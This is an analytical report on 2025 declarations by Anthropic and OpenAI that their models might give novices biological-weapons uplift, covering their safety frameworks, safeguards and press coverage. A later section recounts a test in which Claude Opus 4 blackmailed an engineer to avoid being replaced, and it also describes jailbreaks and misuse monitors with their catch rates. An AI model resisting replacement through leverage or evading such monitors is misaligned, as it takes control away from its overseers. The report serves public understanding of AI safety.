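# Public reaction to AI developers declaring high biological risk capability

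## What did Anthropic and OpenAI declare in 2025?

In 2025, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their newest models might be able to help people with little training make biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so on 22 May. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with a forecast in June and statements about two products in July and August. In each declaration, the company said that a model had reached, might have reached or would soon reach the company's own threshold for dangerous biological capability. Both companies released the models in question with extra protections, and both wrote that they had no proof the models had the dangerous ability.

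Developers test language models for biological danger because much of what makes a model useful to a biologist would also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes making such a weapon as work that demands both knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and usually gets held up at one or more bottlenecks. Developers are therefore much more concerned about help given over weeks of repeated questions than about any single answer.

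Both companies try to estimate novice uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone with little biological training to make a known biological weapon, compared with other tools such as a search engine. They focus on novices because there are so many of them. A state weapons programme already has experts, but a model that could substitute for expertise might greatly increase the number of people able to try. Both companies assume a novice has some technical background, and Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

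### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy dating from September 2023, requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. In the version in force in May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the relevant threshold is CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Models below the threshold need only baseline protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Models above it need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds stricter defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards.

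When a new model is notably more capable than the last one Anthropic fully tested, the policy requires staff to show that it is far enough below the Capability Threshold. They map the likeliest routes to harm and run tests along them. They test versions without the usual refusals, which could hide the model's capabilities, and estimate how far later modifications could raise the scores. They then make their case in a report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument holds. If it does not, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying ASL-3 and testing again to confirm that the stricter ASL-4 is unnecessary. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that this might happen to models "not demonstrably close" to the threshold, simply because it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

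OpenAI has a similar voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it revised that April. The framework covers only very large harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model has High capability if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help that takes the person beyond what they could have done with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. A model has Critical capability, the higher level, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human involvement. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until it has put sufficient safeguards in place.

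OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. The panel uses "holistic judgment" over all the evidence rather than relying on any single score. It then assesses whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

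The two frameworks handle doubt differently. Anthropic's policy prescribes an outcome for cases where the company can't determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's framework lists example findings, but none covers a model that might be High. The closest provision is a promise to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even before a formal finding. So when OpenAI later treated models as High without finding that they were, it was using its discretion more than following a rule.

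Both companies also measure uplift against an old baseline (Anthropic uses the tools of 2023). A model can therefore count as giving uplift even if a rival's current chatbot would help a novice just as much.

### The four declarations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. The company wrote in the model's *System Card* (2025), which reports its tests, risks and safeguards, that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold, but that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". It described the new protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic was satisfied that it had ruled out those risks.

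After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year, and before it had the test results, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to find faults in them that would only show in practice. Its policy also required ASL-3 once the company could not make the case for safety, so Anthropic was obliged to take a step it had already planned. Its launch announcement emphasized the company's own choice, saying that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 and that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

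On 18 June, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blog post that was not about a particular model. "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology," the company wrote. That prediction is the least guarded central sentence in the four declarations. OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o3, was still below High, but the company did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Later in the post, OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how a person would go about making a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse.

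On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself. "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability," the company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), while adding that it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that enough recent improvements, each of which looked minor, could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning has some force, because a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one may never see an improvement large enough to conclude that the threshold has been crossed.

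GPT-5 followed on 7 August. The declaration applied to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model inside the GPT-5 system. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has almost the same caveat as the July document, but in the detailed section on biology OpenAI gave a different reason. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability" and that it was applying the High safeguards "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Outside testers had found the model broadly similar in biological ability to o3, which OpenAI had kept below High. By August, OpenAI had begun to act as if its June forecast had come true, although by its own account that had not clearly happened.

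### "We cannot rule it out" and "it can do this"

"It can do this" is a claim about a model. "We cannot rule it out" is a claim about the evidence, and it can be true of a model that is in fact harmless. Treating a model as over a threshold on the strength of the second claim alone is a precautionary designation, and it comes about in a series of steps:

1. The developer fixes a threshold in advance, along with the safeguards that a model over it must have.
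2. It runs what Anthropic calls rule-out tests, tasks that a dangerous model ought to manage. A model that does badly on them is below the threshold.
3. A model that does well has lost its proof of safety. It has not supplied a proof of danger, because a model may answer hard questions about virology and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench.
4. Proof of danger takes rule-in tests, which have a higher bar and typically involve trials with human participants. These are slow and difficult to run.
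5. If the launch arrives before the evidence is conclusive, the developer applies the safeguards anyway and goes on testing.

A test result can be inconclusive even when the developer sets thresholds beforehand. In one Anthropic trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the score of an internet-only group, and the threshold for significant additional risk at 5 times. People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as that group, which Anthropic judged too close to the lower threshold to rule out the danger.

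The argument for declaring high capability while still uncertain is that leaving out needed safeguards would be worse than adding unneeded ones. Unneeded safeguards use some computing power and block some legitimate questions from biologists, while missing safeguards could contribute to an attack if the model is dangerous. Unneeded safeguards can also be removed later. Anthropic wrote that it might "remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

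The developer gives the same label and safeguards to a model it knows to be dangerous and a model it is unsure about, so people outside the company cannot tell from the label which kind a model is. One reader who had praised the system card commented on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular topic. The reader was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

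The phrase "we cannot rule it out" was informative because Anthropic did rule the danger out for Sonnet 4, and ruled out the ASL-4 level for Opus 4. It meant that a safety argument that had worked for earlier models no longer worked for Opus 4, but it did not establish how dangerous Opus 4 was. In February 2026, when it introduced a rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) called this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models by then passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had expected its thresholds to be clearer.

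### What the declarations switched on

ASL-3 relied mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also reviewed conversations afterwards, paid outsiders who reported ways round the classifiers, and set up a process for fixing those flaws within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions. To protect the model's weights, the company used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying a large model would take a thief long enough to be noticed.

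Anthropic said explicitly that ASL-3 does not address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. ASL-3 is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across a long chain of dangerous questions, but not every jailbreak. It is also not meant to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. A person who gets one alarming answer out of Claude has therefore not necessarily shown that ASL-3 failed. The security standard excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic as a target, roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had previously exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it widened that exemption in a revision that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the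 launch.

OpenAI's June post mostly described safeguards that were planned or already running in early versions, including on o3. ChatGPT Agent was the first release for which OpenAI tied a full set of safeguards to a High designation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. Two monitors covered all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user sees the answer. On deliberately hard test cases, the second monitor caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had chosen to accept false alarms in order to miss less. It could also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It began offering rewards for reported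 jailbreaks and was building a less restricted service for vetted researchers.

For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI reused the same monitors and added rules for its API, which other companies use to build models into their products. This was the first model OpenAI had offered through the API while treating it as High. Developers could now tag their end users, so that OpenAI could act against one person without cutting off a whole business. Developers who declined to tag users after repeated dangerous requests risked losing access.

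### Alarm, precaution and signalling

Journalists, specialists, officials and ordinary readers could interpret these declarations in at least three ways. On the alarm reading, a declaration is news that a serious danger has arrived. On the precaution reading, it is a safety procedure working as designed under uncertainty. On the signalling reading, it is a message to customers, investors, rivals or regulators about the company's power or virtue. The companies' statements give some support to each reading, because they discuss mass death, give uncertainty as the stated reason for the declaration, and come from businesses launching products.

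Four features of a text help to show which reading its writer has adopted.

| Feature | Alarm | Precaution | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline verb | "warns", "could help build" | "activates", "adds", "treats as" | "touts", "claims", "hypes" |
| The company's caveat about evidence | Late in the text, or missing | Beside the main claim | Used against the company: no proof, so why announce it? |
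| Outside voices | People who describe the danger of an attack | Testers and people who know the safety policies | Critics, competitors, people who follow the business |
| Motive attributed to the company | Fear of what the model can do | Following its own policy | Sales, funding, reputation or influence over regulation |

The headline verb is the weakest evidence of the four, because an editor often writes the headline and has little space. "Warns" is also accurate for OpenAI's June post, which was a warning. The position of the caveat is better evidence. Both companies put theirs close to the designation, so a writer who moves it to the fourteenth paragraph, or drops it, has made a choice that changes the meaning. The precaution and signalling views differ mainly on motive, since two writers can report the same facts and caveats and disagree only about why the company spoke. A writer may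 also think a declaration was both an honest precaution and good advertising.

Short news items often mix language that suggests a precaution with language that suggests a confirmed capability. The Decoder, an AI news site, does this in its launch report, *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards*. The headline verb "activates" suggests a precaution, and the article calls ASL-3 "a precautionary move". But it justifies the move on the grounds that the model "shows advanced knowledge of CBRN risks", and that passage doesn't mention that Anthropic had yet to determine whether Opus 4 was over the threshold.

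## How did the press report Anthropic's ASL-3 activation?

Most journalists who wrote about the ASL-3 activation in May 2025 described it as a precaution. They had almost nobody to quote on the weapons risk except one Anthropic executive. Several outlets wrote their headlines about another disclosure from the same launch, a test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer.

### TIME's exclusive

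TIME magazine interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, and published the most detailed article, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It opened with Kaplan's warning that the latest AI systems might help "would-be terrorists" make biological weapons or start a pandemic. Kaplan said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. He said that a person could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". He added that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

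Perrigo introduced the company's uncertainty in the sixth paragraph. Kaplan then said Anthropic was trying to rule out that the model could help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. (McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995.) Kaplan said Anthropic preferred to lean towards caution when it was unsure. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but it was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk.

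The first few paragraphs of one launch-day news story made the activation sound alarming, but the rest explained more clearly than any other news story that day that the designation was precautionary.

Kaplan described performance with Opus 4 in Anthropic's trials as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models, apparently referring to the trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Perrigo left out the score, so TIME's readers could not tell that, though high, it had stayed below the limit Anthropic set beforehand.

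Perrigo also reported that the safeguards were narrow. Kaplan said some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and added, "we're not trying to block every single one of those misuses". Anthropic wanted to stop the worst misuses without making Claude less useful than its rivals. Through its reward programme for jailbreaks, the company had so far learned of one universal jailbreak, which it fixed, and it paid the finder $25,000.

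Perrigo was also sceptical of the policy behind the safeguards, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He pointed out that it is voluntary, that Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying, and that breaking it carries no outside penalty beyond possible reputational damage. He contrasted this with Anthropic's commercial interest in Claude, which was bringing in more than $2 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic argued that the policy gave it a financial reason to finish safeguards on time, because it would lose customers if it had to hold a model back. Perrigo judged that Anthropic had kept to the policy so far, but the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed this the same day in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

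TIME published the article too early on 22 May, took it down and put it back later that morning. Lovely noticed that the restored version was stamped 6:45 am Pacific time but did not reappear until 9:45, and suspected a time-zone mix-up. He was probably right, because Fortune's launch story is timed at 12:45 pm Eastern, which is 9:45 am Pacific. The embargo probably ended then, and someone at TIME had probably entered 9:45 am Eastern instead of Pacific.

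As a result, some people first heard of the designation second-hand, before Anthropic had published its own explanation. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised the TIME article as revealing that the new Claude was "smart enough to potentially help novices create new bioweapons". The summary included the word "potentially" but left out Kaplan's statement that Anthropic didn't know. According to *Time magazine publishes embargoed tech article* (Roush, 2025), VentureBeat also reprinted the TIME text at first, so its earliest readers could have found the caveat by reading on.

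### Four other reports

CNBC, the business news channel, treated the activation as a story about safeguards. Its report also ran on the websites of local NBC stations, including NBC DFW in Dallas–Fort Worth, under a headline that mentioned weapons. The caveat appeared in the last of three bullet points above the text and again in the third paragraph. CNBC also reported that Sonnet 4 did not need the tighter controls, so readers could see that Anthropic had not applied them to everything it released.

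The only quotation from Kaplan in CNBC's report is about whether people can safely delegate a lot of work to the model. He said that the more complex a task is, the more risk there is that the model will "kind of go off the rails". Because the article is about weapons, a reader could easily take this as a comment on weapons. CNBC also wrote that Anthropic was "touting" its new models, a verb that often goes with the signalling reading, but it was referring to their skill at long and complicated tasks.

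The financial newswire RTTNews put the caveat in its second paragraph, earlier than any of the other outlets. But its article, *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model*, changed the meaning slightly. It reported that Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls", whereas Anthropic had written that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. RTTNews' wording sounds as if the tests had come out well. The article also attributed to Kaplan a sentence about models that "may behave unpredictably", which looks like a tidied paraphrase of the CNBC quotation, presented as a direct quote.

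Crouse (2025) covered the activation much like a security update in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, an article for TechRepublic, a site for IT professionals. She gave the limits on outbound network traffic as much prominence as the defences against misuse. In the fourth paragraph she wrote that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, which again claims more than Anthropic knew, though she immediately added that the company could not rule out the risk. Her opening paragraph mentions chemical and nuclear weapons but omits biological ones, the only kind the new classifiers covered at launch.

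Xataka On, the English-language edition of a Spanish technology site, was the most alarming of the four. Pastor's article, *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, combined blackmail and biological weapons in one headline and compared the model to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also wrongly said that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response" to the blackmail, when Anthropic had activated it over CBRN weapons. The body of the article is calmer than the headline. Pastor took his material on biological weapons from TIME, including Kaplan's caveat as well as his remark about COVID, and praised Anthropic for being unusually open.

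| Article | Headline | First caveat | Outside expert on weapons | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | "Triggers Stricter Safeguards" | Sixth paragraph | None | Alarm in the opening, then precaution |
| NBC DFW, from CNBC | Weapons risk | Third bullet point, then third paragraph | None | Precaution |
| RTTNews | "Implements Advanced Safety Controls" | Second paragraph | None | Precaution, with the safety level overstated |
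| Crouse, TechRepublic | "Future-Proofs New AI Model" | Fourth paragraph | None | Precaution |
| Pastor, Xataka On | "AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons" | Sixth paragraph | None | Alarm |

These five articles are a hand-picked sample, so they can't show how common each kind of coverage was in the press as a whole. All five include the caveat, and none interprets the activation as signalling.

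The fourth column seems to me the most important because it shows that the only named person any of the five writers quoted was Kaplan, who worked for the company making the declaration. Perrigo mentioned unnamed "critics" who worried that companies would abandon voluntary policies under competitive pressure. No biologist or biosecurity specialist told readers whether Kaplan's account of the danger was plausible.

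A few reporters read the system card. The Stack, a technology site, described the biology tests in some detail. It reported that Anthropic's testers had found substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but that both new models made "critical errors" that would have stopped many would-be attackers. In a test of DNA design, the models could produce sequences that assembled properly or sequences that got past DNA-synthesis companies' screening, but no model managed both. The Stack concluded that the risks "remain low" and wondered in passing about the marketing value of such warnings. Its conclusion goes further than Anthropic's own. The company had applied ASL-3 because it could not show that the risk was low enough.

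### Was ASL-3 the highest level?

RTTNews called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier safety protocol", although Anthropic's scale has a higher level, ASL-4. On the day Opus 4 launched, the company said it had ruled out the need for protections more advanced than ASL-3. Fortune's *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic had confirmed Opus 4 did not need the highest level, "categorized as ASL-4".

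ASL-3 was the highest level Anthropic had activated up to then. *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), from the Zimbabwean site Techzim, got this right by including "yet" in the phrase "highest internal safety level yet". RTTNews's error is partly excusable because, as Lovely pointed out, Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but did not define the level in as much detail as the company had originally promised.

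Other outlets made a more consequential mistake by treating the level as a grade for the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic was classifying Opus 4 as "a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale", meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". Since a revision in October 2024, however, the levels have referred to sets of safeguards. If Level 3 were a grade, it would mean that Anthropic had found Opus 4 dangerous. Axios left out Anthropic's caveat, which could have corrected that impression.

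Pastor's article was about a Claude model under ASL-3, but it reproduced an older list of levels that described types of AI system and placed "current LLMs, including Claude", at ASL-2.

Some of the confusion came from Anthropic's own staff. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quoted a post by Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at the company, who wrote that the model was so strong that "we had to turn on additional safety mitigations". Leike's sentence expresses no uncertainty, and "had to" is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3. At Fortune, Goldman and Nolan mistakenly wrote that Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 "could meet the ASL-2 threshold", but the company had said it could not rule out a need for ASL-3. They added that the company did not say what had triggered the decision.

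### How far the blackmail test took the headlines

The blackmail story came from the same system card as the biology results. Anthropic's testers placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The scenario left the model two options, accepting replacement or blackmailing the engineer, and it often chose blackmail. When testers allowed it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones such as pleading with the people in charge.

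Nobody appears to have counted how many articles led with each story. The closest study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 31,252 articles from 115 news sites in six countries, but its sample ends in October 2024, seven months before the launch. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 AI-related keywords and collected the articles they could open, which excluded those behind paywalls. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the roughly two thirds of articles that described an effect of AI, and sorted the harmful effects by type of risk with a language model.

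Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common type overall. Left-leaning American outlets gave most attention to these risks, and right-leaning ones to malicious use of AI, which would include a novice making a weapon. If this pattern held in May 2025, how much an American reader heard about ASL-3 would have depended partly on the outlet's politics.

Without a count of the coverage, the best evidence comes from outlets that covered the launch more than once. Axios led with coding on 22 May and mentioned new safety controls without explaining that they were about weapons. The next day it led with deception and blackmail, and mentioned weapons only in half a sentence further down. Fortune's launch story was about competition with OpenAI and Google. A day later, its *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) left ASL-3 to the closing paragraphs.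 Neither outlet put weapons in a headline on either day.

The Decoder split its coverage more evenly across two stories. *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* put the safeguards in the headline but left the caveat to the last paragraph. The second story led with blackmail, but it was the only one of these articles to give the result of the planning trial. The Decoder reported that Opus 4 had raised participants' "success rate" by 2.5 times, just below the ASL-3 threshold. "Success rate" is a little loose, because the trial scored written plans that nobody attempted to carry out.

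The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* doesn't mention ASL-3, biology or weapons, although it carefully explains how artificial the blackmail test was. Journalists noticed at the time that the blackmail was getting more attention than the biology results. The Stack examined the biology results first, then introduced the blackmail as "grabbing more headlines".

I suspect that blackmail was easier to report because the model had done it, if only in a made-up scenario, while the news about biology was that Anthropic did not know what the model could do. The deception story also had an outside source. Axios and Fortune both reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4. Crouse was unusual in comparing the two dangers, and she thought malicious people were a more likely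 threat than a model that blackmails someone unprompted.

The attention to blackmail also affected how people could understand the safeguards. Five days after the launch, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) defended Anthropic's openness and complained about frightening headlines. Goldman wrote that "as a result of its tests" the model had launched with stricter safety protocols than any before it. Her article discusses blackmail and whistleblowing but never mentions biology, so a reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards because the model was scheming. In late June, when Anthropic published more research on blackmail, Fortune (2025) wrote that the newest Claude model had "made headlines for resorting to blackmail".

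## How did the press report OpenAI's warning, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5?

OpenAI's June forecast and its July launch of ChatGPT Agent both led to news stories about biological weapons. When OpenAI designated GPT-5 as having high biological risk capability in August, most stories about the launch didn't mention the designation. This was probably partly because reporters were losing interest in a warning they had heard before, but OpenAI also seems to have done less in August to draw their attention to the designation.

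### June: an interview and its retellings

On the day OpenAI published its forecast, its executives also gave interviews for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. The main interviewee was Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems. OpenAI's blog post had not named any model that would reach High capability, but Heidecke said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it. Axios noted that he gave no date, although its headline called the models "imminent". ChatGPT Agent came out 29 days later.

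Under the label "Reality check", Axios told readers that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of biological weapon. The company's concern was novice uplift, and Heidecke said it was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". This correction was useful because the High threshold covers known threats, and readers could easily have imagined an AI inventing a plague. But it gave no idea of how sure OpenAI was. In its blog post, OpenAI had conceded that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. Axios left this out, as did Fortune, SiliconANGLE and eWeek in the stories they published over the next two days.

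Heidecke also said that 99 per cent accuracy, or even "one in 100,000", would not be enough for systems that detect and prevent harmful use. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he told Axios. He added that human monitors would have to catch whatever the software missed in time to "prevent the harm from materializing".

That is a very demanding standard. A month later, OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT Agent's second monitor was about 84 per cent on hard test cases. That monitor was only one layer of protection, so the figure does not show that the whole system fell short of the standard. The difference was still worth asking OpenAI about, but neither of the July stories discussed below raised it.

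The next morning, Nolan (2025) retold the interview for Fortune in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*. She credited Axios and kept Heidecke's forecast and his remark about known threats, but she introduced the "near perfection" quotation as a point about the need for "highly accurate testing systems". That evening, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025) went further, reporting that Heidecke thought the only way to reduce the risk was to build better systems for assessing models before release.

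Within two days, SiliconANGLE had reported a remark about catching dangerous users as a remark about testing models. OpenAI had admitted that it could not measure with certainty how dangerous its models were, but a SiliconANGLE reader would have thought the company was aiming for near-perfect measurement.

SiliconANGLE named only Axios, but it probably worked from Nolan's article too. Both articles include the same facts about Claude Opus 4, among them the blackmail test and a missing training dataset that Anthropic had to restore because early versions would help plan terrorist attacks. Both also treat ASL-3 as a grade for the model. Nolan wrote that models in this level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", and SiliconANGLE wrote that the designation means Opus 4 is "powerful enough to potentially be used" in making biological weapons. Neither article mentioned Anthropic's statement,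 made four weeks earlier, that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold.

The press also made smaller errors. The summary above Nolan's article described High as OpenAI's "highest risk tier", but Critical is higher. Heidecke had said that "we're not yet in the world" where AI creates completely unknown threats. SiliconANGLE turned this statement about timing into reassurance, reporting that OpenAI "isn't worried" about such threats.

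eWeek, a site for technology professionals, used the blog post instead of the interview. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, quoted OpenAI's own definition of High, listed the planned safeguards and left Heidecke out. She was the only one of the four writers to bring in research from outside the AI companies. Her examples included the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of expert knowledge about viruses and laboratory methods, on which she reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o had beaten most human virologists. She also thought it "notable" that the post appeared a day after OpenAI accepted a $200 million contract from the US Department of Defense, though she didn't say why.

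| Article | Who the novice is | Limited to known threats? | What has to be nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Someone without a background in biology | Yes, with Heidecke's quotation | Detecting and stopping misuse |
| Nolan, Fortune | "No scientific background" in the summary, "limited scientific knowledge" in the text | Yes, with the quotation | Testing systems |
| SiliconANGLE | Someone with "only limited scientific knowledge" | Yes, but without "yet" | Testing models before release |
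| Jackson, eWeek | Someone with "basic relevant training" | No, and it also mentions skilled attackers | Not mentioned |

The second column matters because OpenAI's definition assumes a novice with some relevant training. A threshold for people with no scientific background would be harder for a model to reach, so three of the four articles made the forecast sound more dramatic than it was. BGR, a consumer technology site, also went back to the blog post, quoted the definition in full and reported that o3 was still below the threshold.

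All four articles omitted the statement in OpenAI's post that access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier", though not an absolute one. Jackson quoted the sentence immediately before it. Axios ended with a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, about the importance of US-led AI infrastructure, which none of the others repeated.

The June coverage was therefore firmer than the blog post, but OpenAI is partly to blame because the post's central sentence was unqualified and reporters repeated it. In July the company put its doubts in the same sentence as its reasons, which makes it easier to check how reporters handled those doubts.

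### July: what happened to the caveat

The caveat in the ChatGPT Agent system card was that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Fortune kept it and Semafor cut it.

The day after the launch, Fortune published Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid…*, with a headline as firm as any in the coverage of OpenAI. Nolan opened with a joke about a product that could book travel, make slides "and, just maybe, build a biological weapon". In her second paragraph, she wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. High means that when OpenAI has found that a model is over the threshold, but OpenAI had made no such finding about ChatGPT Agent.

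In the fourth paragraph of her article, Nolan quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, saying that the company couldn't be sure. She reported in the fifth that OpenAI called the classification precautionary, and in the sixth that definitive evidence was lacking, citing Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company. Anyone who read half the article would have understood OpenAI's position and noticed that it contradicted the headline.

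Barak made his comments on social media, where he wrote that some people might think "biorisk is not real" and that models only provide what a search would find. "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today," he wrote. He said evaluations by OpenAI and its experts showed that the risk was "very real". He wrote that "we can't say for sure that this model can enable a novice" to do severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

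Barak was sure that the model offered more than a search engine does, but unsure whether that would be enough for a novice to succeed. He also explained why OpenAI worried about biology in particular. Materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, he argued, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. Without safeguards, ChatGPT Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge, though Barak did not claim that it would supply the skills.

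The test results in OpenAI's system card fit this fairly well. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. But they thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical laboratory skills and good judgement. The model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

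SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, got similarly mixed results. It chose ten very hard questions that o3 usually got wrong and that mostly required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On the hardest questions from SecureBio's virology test, where searching helped less, the agent failed just as o3 had. In one of OpenAI's own tests, on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the agent scored below the median expert but above earlier models.

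Barak therefore had good grounds for saying that the model did more than a search engine. As he acknowledged, the tests did not show whether a novice could use that help to make a weapon. Nolan's article included none of these results, so her readers had to trust him on both points.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) was a three-paragraph item in a daily newsletter, published five days after the launch. It reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from a sentence in OpenAI's system card, but Semafor left out the caveat just before them, "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could".

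The item uses "might" and "potentially", so a careful reader would not have taken the danger as proven, and it ends by noting that OpenAI was taking precautions. But a reader could not have learned from it that the designation was itself a precaution. Some specialists liked the omitted half of the sentence best. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

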